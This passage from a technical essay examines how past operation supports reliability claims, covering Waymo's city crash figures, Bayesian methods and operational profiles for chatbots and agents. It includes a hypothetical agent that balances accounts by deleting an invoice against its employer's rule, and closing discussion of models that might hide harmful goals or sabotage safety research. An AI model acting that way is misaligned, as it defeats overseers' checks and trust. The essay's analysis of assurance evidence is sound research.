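This is good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers in the conditions where they drove, but it does not by itself show that they will be safer in a new city. Chen and colleagues reweight human crashes to match Waymo's past driving. To predict how safe the cars will be in a new city, an engineer has to reweight Waymo's crashes to match its future driving there, which requires knowing how often the cars crash in each kind of condition.

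Waymo's results by city show how far such a prediction can go wrong:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

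An analyst who assumed that the 90% reduction in San Francisco would also apply in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles there. The actual rate is about 3.5 times as high. Assuming the same crash rate per mile as in San Francisco would have given a better prediction, because Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Even so, Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is 28% higher than in San Francisco.

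These figures suggest a rate of perhaps 0.5 to 0.9 for a sixth city, if it resembles the first five. But Waymo chose where to start and when to expand, presumably based on where it expected its cars to do well. The five cities are therefore not a random sample, and the next one could differ from all of them in a way that affects the rate.

The figures for rarer crashes are also less certain than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that Waymo's rate is below 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where its much longer record gives a limit of 0.045, well below the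 human rate of 0.15.

### Expanding in stages

Waymo began in easier places. Chen and colleagues report that its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a south-western district where human drivers crash less than elsewhere in the city. The adjusted human benchmark therefore started below the city average, rose above it as the service spread towards the busy north-east, and then levelled off. In Arizona, the adjustment was 1% for Waymo's earlier fleet of Chrysler minivans, which drove only in the suburb of Chandler, and 14% for the Jaguars that replaced them, which also drove in central Phoenix.

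If the north-east made up 2% of the early miles and 40% of the later ones, the scale factor would be 20, and a million clean miles from the early period would count as only 50,000 for the later one. When the company expands in stages, it collects the first miles in a new area with a small fleet, so if the cars handle the area badly, they harm fewer people before anyone notices. Expanding this way doesn't make the old miles any more relevant to the new area.

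### Conditions the record hardly contains

Waymo's comparison includes little driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much. It includes fog, rain and blowing sand only up to certain limits, beyond which the cars don't operate. It covers only surface streets, because the cars had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since prepared benchmarks for human drivers on freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

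Freeways are not necessarily easier for driverless cars, even though people have fewer fatal crashes per mile on them. Freeway driving involves different demands, such as responding when police hold back traffic because a section is closed for construction.

Most freeway miles contain no closures, so an engineer who wants to know how well a car handles closures should count closures rather than miles. If the cars had handled 30 closures, all correctly, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per closure would be about 10%, whether they had driven 10,000 freeway miles or 10 million. The engineer would also have to count closures marked with cones separately from those where police direct the traffic, since a car might handle one kind and not the other.

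On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

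The cars had met single dark signals before, but thousands at the same time were a new demand, and a record of signals failing one by one would have been little use for predicting it. If a demand includes everything that affects the result, it includes how many other cars are already waiting for help, so the size of the fleet is part of the operational profile. With a tenth as many cars, the same power cut would have produced about a tenth as many requests, and the remote workers might have kept up. By adding cars, Waymo changed the conditions for its fleet even in a city where it had driven for years.

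A table of injury crashes might not include a car's failure at a road closure or an unlit traffic light. A car that blocks a junction may hurt nobody but still delay an ambulance. To find out whether its cars will cope with such events, a company has to define the failure it is worried about and record every occasion when it could have happened.

### Carrying confidence to a new city

Bayesian methods can combine miles from an old city with an assessor's beliefs about the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers deaths per mile. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the usual formula, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as those drivers. Waymo's total is now close to that, but the formula applies only if the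 car hasn't changed and has had no deaths. Waymo's miles cover many versions of its software, and the company says it can't yet make a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

Zhao and colleagues assume that every mile has the same chance of a death and that miles are independent. They also suppose that, before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. The assessor might believe this because the car has a simple safety monitor that engineers have checked thoroughly. Like the method for winter and summer driving, theirs uses the least favourable beliefs that fit the assessor's stated confidence. The company needs only 69 million miles without a death if the assessor starts 90% confident, and 476 million if the assessor starts 10% confident.

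Now suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in City A, and the company wants to use it in City B. The assessor has to say how likely it is that the car is at least as safe in City B as in City A. The number of further miles without a death that it must drive in City B, to support the same claim there, depends heavily on the answer:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B |
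|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Clean miles in City A can rule out a car that is unsafe in both cities, but not one that is almost perfect in City A and unsafe in City B. An assessor who is 80% confident that City B is no worse has to allow a 20% chance of the second kind of car. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, no number of miles in City A could then raise the assessor's confidence about City B above 78%.

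Too many clean miles in City A can even make the assessor less confident that the car is safe in City B. An extremely long clean record is slightly more likely if the car is almost perfect in City A than if it merely meets its safety target there, so the assessor starts to favour the first possibility, under which the car may be dangerous in City B. Salako and Zhao found a similar effect when they allowed for doubts about whether tests are independent.

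The company needs more miles in City B (170 million) than it needed in City A (69 million), even though it started in City A with no record, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the car was probably 100 times as safe as a human driver in City A. For City B, the method uses only the weaker belief that the car is probably at least as safe there as in City A. If the engineering evidence supports the stronger belief for City B too, the assessor should use that belief there directly.

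A company might count how often a safety driver has to take over from the car, because takeovers happen far more often than fatal crashes and could provide evidence sooner. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a fall in takeovers as proof of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss real danger. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers could fall even if the remaining dangers are as serious as before. A trend over many software versions also can't show that the latest version is better than the one before.

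### Bootstrapping from safe operation

Even if a company can't show that its cars will be safe for their whole lives, it may be able to show that they will probably be safe for the next few months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest using such short-term predictions to decide how fast a fleet should grow. If a few vehicles operate without a mishap, that justifies operating more of them for a while, and so on.

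Suppose the assessor believes with probability P that the vehicles have no design fault that could cause a mishap. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden during all the operation so far. The probability of no mishap during a further period k times as long is then

(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹)/(P + (1 − P)x).

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes this probability smallest. If P is 0.92 and k is 5, the smallest probability is about 0.95. An assessor who is 92% confident at the start can therefore be 95% confident that the vehicles will operate safely for five times as long as they already have. Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon.

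The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles start work every month. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

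The example is about vehicles in restricted places such as mines, where it may be reasonable to believe there are no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to believe this of cars on public roads. For the first stage of testing such cars, they start from 80% confidence that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres. This supports a horizon three times as long as the past operation, at 90% confidence. A company could test one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there were no mishaps, it could then run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

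This calculation assumes that the vehicles keep working in the same environments, at the same times and on the same kinds of trip. Moving to a new city breaks that assumption. In the worst case, the vehicles' only fault never causes a mishap in the old city but soon causes one in the new city. The old record then provides no evidence about that fault, so an assessor who was 92% confident at the start remains so, however long the record is. To get a longer horizon, the company has to start again with a few cars in the new city or justify a belief that the new city is no more dangerous for them than the old one.

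The method also works only on a record without mishaps. Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, so an assessor could use the method only for a narrower kind of event that has not yet happened, such as a death caused by the driving software.

### Why "no worse" can still be too optimistic

An assessor who is certain that a car is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one can still be too optimistic about its safety in the new one. This can happen when the assessor takes the seemingly cautious approach of applying everything they believe about the car in the old city unchanged to the new one, then updating those beliefs as the car drives there. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a new system that replaces an old one, and the mathematics is the same for one car in two cities.

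Suppose the assessor thinks the car is equally likely to never fail in the old city or to fail on one trip in ten. In the new city, the assessor thinks it is equally likely to never fail or to fail on one trip in 100. The new city is therefore never worse, and may be ten times better. The car then completes 50 trips there without failing.

If the assessor uses the beliefs from the old city, the expected chance of failure on the next trip falls to about 0.0005 after these 50 trips, because a car that fails on one trip in ten would almost certainly have failed by now. But the improvement to one failure in 100 trips makes the remaining danger harder to detect, since a car with that failure rate has a 61% chance of completing 50 trips without failing. With the correct beliefs for the new city, the expected chance of failure is about 0.004, more than seven times as high.

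Zhao and colleagues avoid this mistake by assuming that an unsafe car is only just over the permitted limit, where driving is least likely to expose it. They still need a probability that the new city is no worse, and even a small doubt about this matters. Littlewood and colleagues show that if a system's old pfd is known to be 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no higher, the expected pfd before any new testing could be as high as about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, which more driving in the old city would not reduce.

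## What an operational profile could mean for a general-purpose AI system

A driverless taxi company can list the streets its cars use and count how often they drive along each. A chatbot company has no such list, because its users can type anything. Its log may contain billions of requests, but before an assessor can compare them with future use, someone has to decide what counts as one demand, which demands belong to the same class, and which answers are failures.

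### One request to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to find out why March's invoices don't match the bank statement, and to correct the spreadsheet. The request is one sentence long, but a demand includes everything that affects the run:

| Part of the demand | Example |
|---|---|
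| Standing instructions | The employer's rule that the agent must never delete a row |
| Request | The bookkeeper's wording, spelling and language |
| Conversation so far | An earlier message about a customer who pays in euros |
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent kept from February |
| Files | The spreadsheet and the bank statement, including their layout |
| Retrieved pages | A page of exchange rates as it stood that day |
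| Tool results | The output of each search or formula, including errors and delays |
| Permissions and surroundings | Whether the agent may edit the accounts, and whether a colleague has the file open |
| Random sampling | The random numbers that help choose each word of the answer |

Random sampling matters because a language model writes a word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece and usually picks one at random, so the same request can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An assessor could count the random numbers as part of the demand, which would make the program deterministic again. But it is usually more practical to leave them out and give each request x its own chance of failure, r(x). The pfd is then

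Σ p(x)r(x).

For a conventional program, r(x) is always 0 or 1. If r(x) is 0.2, the request has an 80% chance of being logged as a success and a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. One logged success therefore doesn't guarantee that even an identical request would succeed again.

Tool results pose a different problem, because they depend on what the agent does. If it opens the wrong sheet at the second step, it will read the wrong figures at the third. So a company can't simply record one agent's tool results and replay them to another, which may ask for something the recording doesn't contain. Zhao suggests that the unit for an agent may have to be a complete task, with a defined start and end, and that its operational profile must cover the available tools, the agent's permissions and any human help. Zhao leaves a full method for agents to future research.

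Short requests such as "hello" recur often, but longer ones rarely do. If a user has only three sensible choices for each word of a 40-word request, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible versions. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, it would take about 13 million years to receive each version once, and attached files would add even more versions.

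An assessor must therefore group demands into classes. In Musa's method, developers list a program's operations, which differ in their code. A language model performs much the same calculations on a recipe as on a tax return, so developers cannot draw up such a list from its code. Counting execution paths, as Ehrenberger proposed, would not help much either.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide up the inputs geometrically instead of listing operations. Their method is for classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category, such as the digit shown in an image. An image with two pixels would be a point in a square, with each pixel's brightness measured along its own axis. An image with 784 pixels is a point in 784-dimensional space.

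They cut this space into m small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong, then the overall probability of misclassification is

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

This is the same sum as for demand classes, with cells as the classes.

To estimate Opᵢ, Zhao and colleagues spread a little probability around each recorded input and add up the results, a technique called kernel density estimation. To estimate λᵢ, they generate random inputs within the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. This measures the classifier's local robustness, meaning how well it performs when an input changes slightly. The upper bound on λ at 97.5% confidence is its estimated mean plus 1.96 times its standard deviation.

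They also need the right answer for each generated input. Other researchers had found that, in real sets of images, pictures from different categories always differ by some minimum amount. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should share one right answer. A labelled example gives the answer for its whole cell. They assume the classifier always fails in a cell whose examples have different labels. If a cell has no labelled examples, they use the answer the classifier gives most often there.

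They tried the method on three sets of points on a square and two well-known sets of images:

| Data | Cells examined | Error on test data | Average error per cell | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from a Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
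| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The Siemens points show why the profile matters. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common, so weighting the cells by their probability raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. (The printed 97.5% bound is also 0.49%, but the formula gives about 0.9% from the printed variance. The column of variances may in fact contain standard deviations.)

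These estimates are hard to reconcile with the errors on test data. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the error on test data is already a fair estimate of λ, yet for the sparse points their method gives only a tenth of that error. The rule for empty cells is a likely reason, because if the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the rule counts all its wrong answers as right. The gap is much smaller for the dense points, which probably leave fewer cells empty. For the images, the estimate is higher than the test error, probably because the method also counts mistakes on slightly altered images. Those alterations may or may not occur in real use.

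The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension is divided into 250 slices, a square has 62,500 cells, and the space of 784-pixel images has about 10¹⁸⁸⁰. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16, and examined only the most probable cells. An assessor could assume that the classifier always fails in the other cells, but if the examined cells cover 99% of use, this assumption adds one percentage point to λ, which is too much for most safety claims.

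Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that several things remain difficult, including estimating a profile in so many dimensions, finding the right answer where nobody has labelled an example, and working out how inputs naturally vary within a cell. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

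Cells are even harder to use for text. "Delete the files that are not in use" and "Delete the files that are now in use" differ by a single letter, but an agent that treated them alike could do great damage. Researchers can convert texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are usually close together when the texts have similar meanings. But Zhao warns that having close embeddings doesn't establish that two requests are the same demand.

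### Extensions to language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, group tasks by subject instead. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python. Let Wᵢ be the share of use in domain i, Ωᵢⱼ the share of that domain in subdomain j, and θᵢⱼ the model's success rate there. The overall success rate is

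p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼθᵢⱼ,

and the chance of completing n independent tasks in a row is pⁿ. A model with a success rate of 85% has only a 20% chance of completing ten in a row.

HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method in which results in one subdomain also affect the estimates for others in the same domain, so success at one kind of Python task raises the estimated chance of success at another. An assessor who can't settle on one prior belief can enter a range of them and get a range of estimates.

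Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models, with two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. The GPT-4o scores in the earlier example, where a harder mix of reading questions roughly tripled the error rate, came from these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets, so the same change would raise its error rate only from about 11% to 15%. The more evenly a model performs across classes, the less an error in the profile matters. (The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o, however. Its table of scores puts the model last of the four on the hard questions, while its discussion puts it second.)

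The operational profile in these calculations comes from the sizes of the test sets, which make reading questions 85% of use and programming 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say this is only a stand-in for real usage data and would not be suitable for an actual deployment.

HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new conversation, which excludes agents and long chats. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by using a hidden Markov model. The conversation is always in one of several states that can't be observed directly, each with its own success rates. An early misunderstanding might put the conversation in a bad state, where failures cluster. The paper's experiments with Claude and OpenAI models suggest that ignoring this dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

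For example, suppose that in 90% of conversations, 2% of the tasks fail, and in the other 10%, half fail. A log of 50 conversations with 20 tasks each contains 1,000 tasks, but it measures the average failure rate only about as precisely as 140 independent tasks would.

### How companies and researchers measure use

Since test sets are a poor substitute for a profile, an assessor would prefer to know what people ask. The best-known study of this is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

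There were too many messages for people to read, and OpenAI did not want its researchers to read any. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how the company classifies messages in a later release covering 1.8 million conversations up to December 2025. One program removes personal information, then a language model classifies each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The process cuts each message off at 5,000 characters, so anything unusual near the end of a long document doesn't affect how the message is classified.

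The resulting mix depends on the unit of counting, so an assessor has to count use in the same unit as failures. The 2025 study first sampled conversations and then picked a message from each, while the later release samples messages directly, and OpenAI says that the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. Suppose that half of all conversations are about programming and have ten messages each, while the other half are quick questions with two messages each. Programming then makes up 83% of messages.

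OpenAI leaves out business accounts, people under 18, deleted conversations, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, and banned accounts. These exclusions protect privacy, but they could distort a profile used to support a safety claim. People may be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive subjects, and many of the misuse attempts that an assessor most needs to count may come from banned accounts.

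The sorting is also uncertain. OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot agreed to share. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the check used only 149 conversations, and the people labelling them agreed only moderately about topics, with a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

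Sorting errors distort estimates most for rare classes. Suppose a dangerous kind of request grows from 0.1% of use to 1%, and the sorting program finds all such requests but also wrongly includes 1% of all other requests. The measured share then grows from 1.1% to 2.0%. The assessor would calculate a scale factor of 1.8 when the true one is 10.

Other researchers classify use differently. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorts the Australian part of WildChat by whether a request is for work, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, and which of seven topic groups it belongs to. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) uses 15 topics. Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 different work tasks in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

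The classes can also come from the data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's, uses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For each country, a program groups similar conversations into 500 small clusters, then merges these into 36 to 53 topics. This leaves 5% to 9% of conversations without a class. Each country has its own list of topics, so an assessor can't calculate the ratio of new share to old until someone matches the lists. The study does this by combining the topics into ten broad themes, which loses much of the detail.

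### How the mix changes

All of these measurements show use changing. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% of ChatGPT use to more than 70% over the period they studied. United Nations University reported that, over about a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's January report, but Anthropic (2026) put their share at 19% in March, as people used the chatbot for more varied tasks and moved coding to other products.

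Use also varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the date. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

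The mix also differs between users. United Nations University reports that 57% of messages from people in computing and mathematical jobs concern work, about twice the share for all users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* finds that casual conversation makes up a larger share among heavier users. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the same participants brought up a wider range of topics over time, including more about health and mental health. A provider's profile could therefore shift even without new customers. Providers also gain new customers, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries.

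If topics were satisfactory demand classes, an assessor could use Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor to adjust for these changes:

| Change in use | Ratio of new share to old |
|---|---|
| Non-work messages on ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | At least 1.3 |
| Seeking information on ChatGPT, over about a year | 1.7 |
| Personal conversations with Claude, weekday to weekend | 1.4 |
| Tax conversations with Claude, average May day to 14 April | 8 |

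Most of these ratios are small. A scale factor of 1.7 would raise a bound of 1 in 1,000 to only 1.7 in 1,000, and a log covering a whole year would already include the tax season. By this measure, even the rapid changes in how people use chatbots would only slightly weaken a claim based on past use.

### Why topics make poor demand classes

That reassuring result depends on the failure rate within each topic staying the same, which there is good reason to doubt. The donated-conversations study points out that OpenAI's "seeking information" category includes interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions.

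Suppose a topic includes both trivia and questions about symptoms, and a chatbot gets 1% of the trivia and 10% of the symptom questions wrong. If symptom questions make up 5% of the topic, the chatbot's failure rate on the topic is about 1.5%. If they grow to 40%, the rate is 4.6%, about three times as high. The scale factor is still 1, because the topic's share of all use hasn't changed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* suggests that such a shift is realistic, since its participants turned to more sensitive subjects over time.

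Finer topics would help with this example, but two people can also make the same request in different ways. Zhao therefore proposes a second layer of the profile. Let K(x | d) be the proportion of people with request d who put it in the form x. The pfd is then

Σ_d p(d) Σ_x K(x | d)r(x).

Suppose one user in ten pastes in a badly formatted table, and the model fails 30% of the time for those users and 2% of the time for everyone else. The true failure rate is 4.8%, but testers who use only tidy tables will report 2%.

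Real models can be sensitive to format. The largest difference Sclar and colleagues reported was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023. That result doesn't show how sensitive current models are or how often users happen to choose a bad format, and an assessor would need data on both.

More recent evidence suggests that failure rates depend on the user. In its March report, Anthropic found that experienced users were more likely to get a successful response. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the comparison used a million conversations from February 2026, and that people with at least six months' experience still did better after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. Some of the difference may be due to people with poor results giving up before six months. Whatever the cause, a record from experienced users would make the product look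 more reliable than newcomers will find it.

People also work with a model in different ways within the same topic. Anthropic's June report compares how people wrote blog posts and articles in its chat products and in Claude Code, its programming agent. The requests were similar, but the median chat took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session had a single instruction from a person. The user in a long chat has many chances to notice and correct a mistake, whereas an agent given one instruction makes most of the decisions alone. A log of successful chats about blog posts is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will handle the same topic.

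Long conversations also change what the model has to process. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 reading questions in one conversation without clearing its history, which grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then examined how their estimates would change if the accumulated history raised the success rate from 91.5% to 94.5%, which would cut the failure rate by more than a third. This was a test of their method, not a measurement of ordinary long chats. A count of topics would not reveal such a change in either direction.

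A profile based only on topics also misses changes in language. If a company whose users write in English expands to Brazil, its new users might ask for recipes, emails and tax advice in the same proportions as before, but almost always in Portuguese. If the assessor treats each language as a separate class, the English record contains no tests of the Portuguese class, so somebody has to test the model in Portuguese.

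Splitting classes this way quickly increases the amount of testing needed. With 24 topics, ten languages and five ranges of conversation length, there are 1,200 classes. To support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence whatever the future mix of classes, each class needs about 3,000 answers without a failure, or 3.6 million in total. If a person takes five minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes 300,000 hours. These classes don't account for the user's experience, the attached files or the agent's tools.

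### Judging open-ended answers

A program can check a response when the request has a definite right answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the correct total. Checking is harder for an email or advice about a quarrel, because there is no complete specification for a good response and what one user wants may annoy another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the definition of failure to the assessor because it depends on the application.

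Even for code, the definition of a solved problem changes the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of the programming problems when allowed one attempt at each, and 49.4% when a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts passed the tests. The second definition suits a user who can run the tests and pick the best attempt, but it would mislead a user who sees only one.

A refusal is also hard to classify. If a chatbot declines to give a medicine's dose, a nurse may count that as a failure and a regulator as a success. Zhao cites research by Zhou and colleagues that separates correct answers, wrong answers and avoidance. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. People checking the answers missed some of these errors, especially on difficult questions. A log based on users'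 complaints would also leave out errors that users didn't notice.

People also disagree about how well an interaction went. According to Thoughtful Technologist, the people who labelled conversations for OpenAI's study agreed on this barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13), and far less than they agreed on topics.

Companies often use another language model as the judge because it can mark millions of answers cheaply. Zhao notes that such judges can favour answers that are longer, in a particular position, or from the same model as the judge. Using several judges doesn't solve this if they share a bias, because they will agree on the wrong mark.

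A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that a chatbot fails on 1% of requests, and that the judge catches 80% of these failures but also wrongly flags 2% of good answers. It will flag about 2.8% of all answers, most of which are fine. If o is the proportion of answers flagged, c the proportion of failures caught and f the proportion of good answers wrongly flagged, the assessor can correct for this with

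q = (o − f)/(c − f).

But the correction is very sensitive to f. An assessor who believes f is 2% when it is really 2.5% would estimate a failure rate of 1.6% instead of 1%. If f is really 1.2%, the same assessor's estimate would fall to about zero. To measure f to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 19,000 good answers.

An agent's actions have to be checked as well as its final answer. The bookkeeper's agent might make the accounts balance by deleting an invoice. If its summary also looked convincing, a judge given only the result would record a success. The oracle would also have to check each change to the spreadsheet against the employer's rule that the agent may not delete rows.

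### Narrow products built on a general model

Many companies build a product for one purpose on top of a general model. They don't need a profile of everything people might ask, and a coarse one may be good enough. Zhao describes a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bills. It can read a limited summary of the account and the company's policies, and it can recommend passing the customer to a member of staff, but it can't change the account.

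One demand is a whole conversation about a billing dispute. The conversation ends with an answer or a referral to staff, or when the customer gives up or the conversation reaches its length limit. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the dispute has been resolved. The company will accept the chatbot only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure.

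In Zhao's invented result, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the chatbot yet. About 670 independent conversations with 12 serious failures would give these figures. With the same failure rate in about 1,500 conversations, which a company's staff could realistically check, the bound would fall just below 2.5%.

This is much easier than assessing the general model. The company's records of past disputes show roughly how often each kind occurs, and most answers can be checked against its written policies. The failure limit of 2.5% is also fairly lenient. If an unfamiliar kind of dispute makes up 0.2% of future conversations, it can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. That might be acceptable under a 2.5% limit, but it would invalidate a claim that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

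However, customers can still use the product for things outside its intended purpose, such as pasting in a solicitor's letter or asking for advice about debt, and the general model underneath may well answer. The company can add a filter that passes such requests to staff, but it then has to measure how many the filter misses. It also has to watch for changes in its own policies, which can make a previously correct answer wrong, and for new versions of the model, which would need a new assessment.

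With these precautions, the usage history could support a claim about the billing chatbot for similar customers. It would be much weaker evidence about a tax adviser built on the same model, because the two products would differ in their instructions, documents, typical requests and definition of failure.

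## What past use and testing of AI systems can and cannot predict

A company can leave its billing chatbot unchanged while the record of its use grows, but every few months developers replace the general models that such chatbots are built on. OpenAI, for example, deployed four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. So when a developer cites earlier deployments as evidence that a new model is safe, the record usually comes from a different model.

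### The argument from earlier deployment

For an AI system, the proven-in-use argument runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: The new system is the same as the earlier one, or similar in everything that affects its safety.

Premise 2: Somebody would have noticed any serious failure of the earlier system.

Premise 3: The earlier system had enough use to support the claim.

Premise 4: Failures were independent, and the chance of failure stayed the same throughout the record.

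Premise 5: People will use the new system for the same tasks, in the same proportions, with the same tools and permissions.

Conclusion: Serious failures will be acceptably rare.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies a version of this argument to Claude Mythos Preview. It considers the risk that a model might have unintended harmful goals and might act on them, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic saw no warning signs after releasing its earlier models, and it reasons that those models could not have hidden such goals reliably across so much use. It concludes that its way of developing models probably tends not to produce such goals, and that Mythos Preview, which came from a broadly similar process, probably lacks them too.

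Anthropic still counts this continuity argument as some evidence, but gives it "less overall weight" than before because Mythos Preview differs in capability from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by more than earlier models differed from theirs.

The earlier models' clean record is reassuring only because those models were too limited to conceal anything. A more capable model might be able to conceal problems, and its clean record would then be weaker evidence than theirs. Premise 2 therefore becomes harder to defend as models improve, even if Premise 1 holds.

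In a report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set out conditions that a later model would have to meet for the same analysis to cover it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release so that the analysis could apply to later models, which have no deployment records of their own when their developer has to decide whether to release them.

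METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the corresponding argument for Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents". But METR did not think the good behaviour of the previous model, Opus 4.5, gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes in scale and training were too large. It wanted experimental evidence that such changes leave a model's behaviour much the same.

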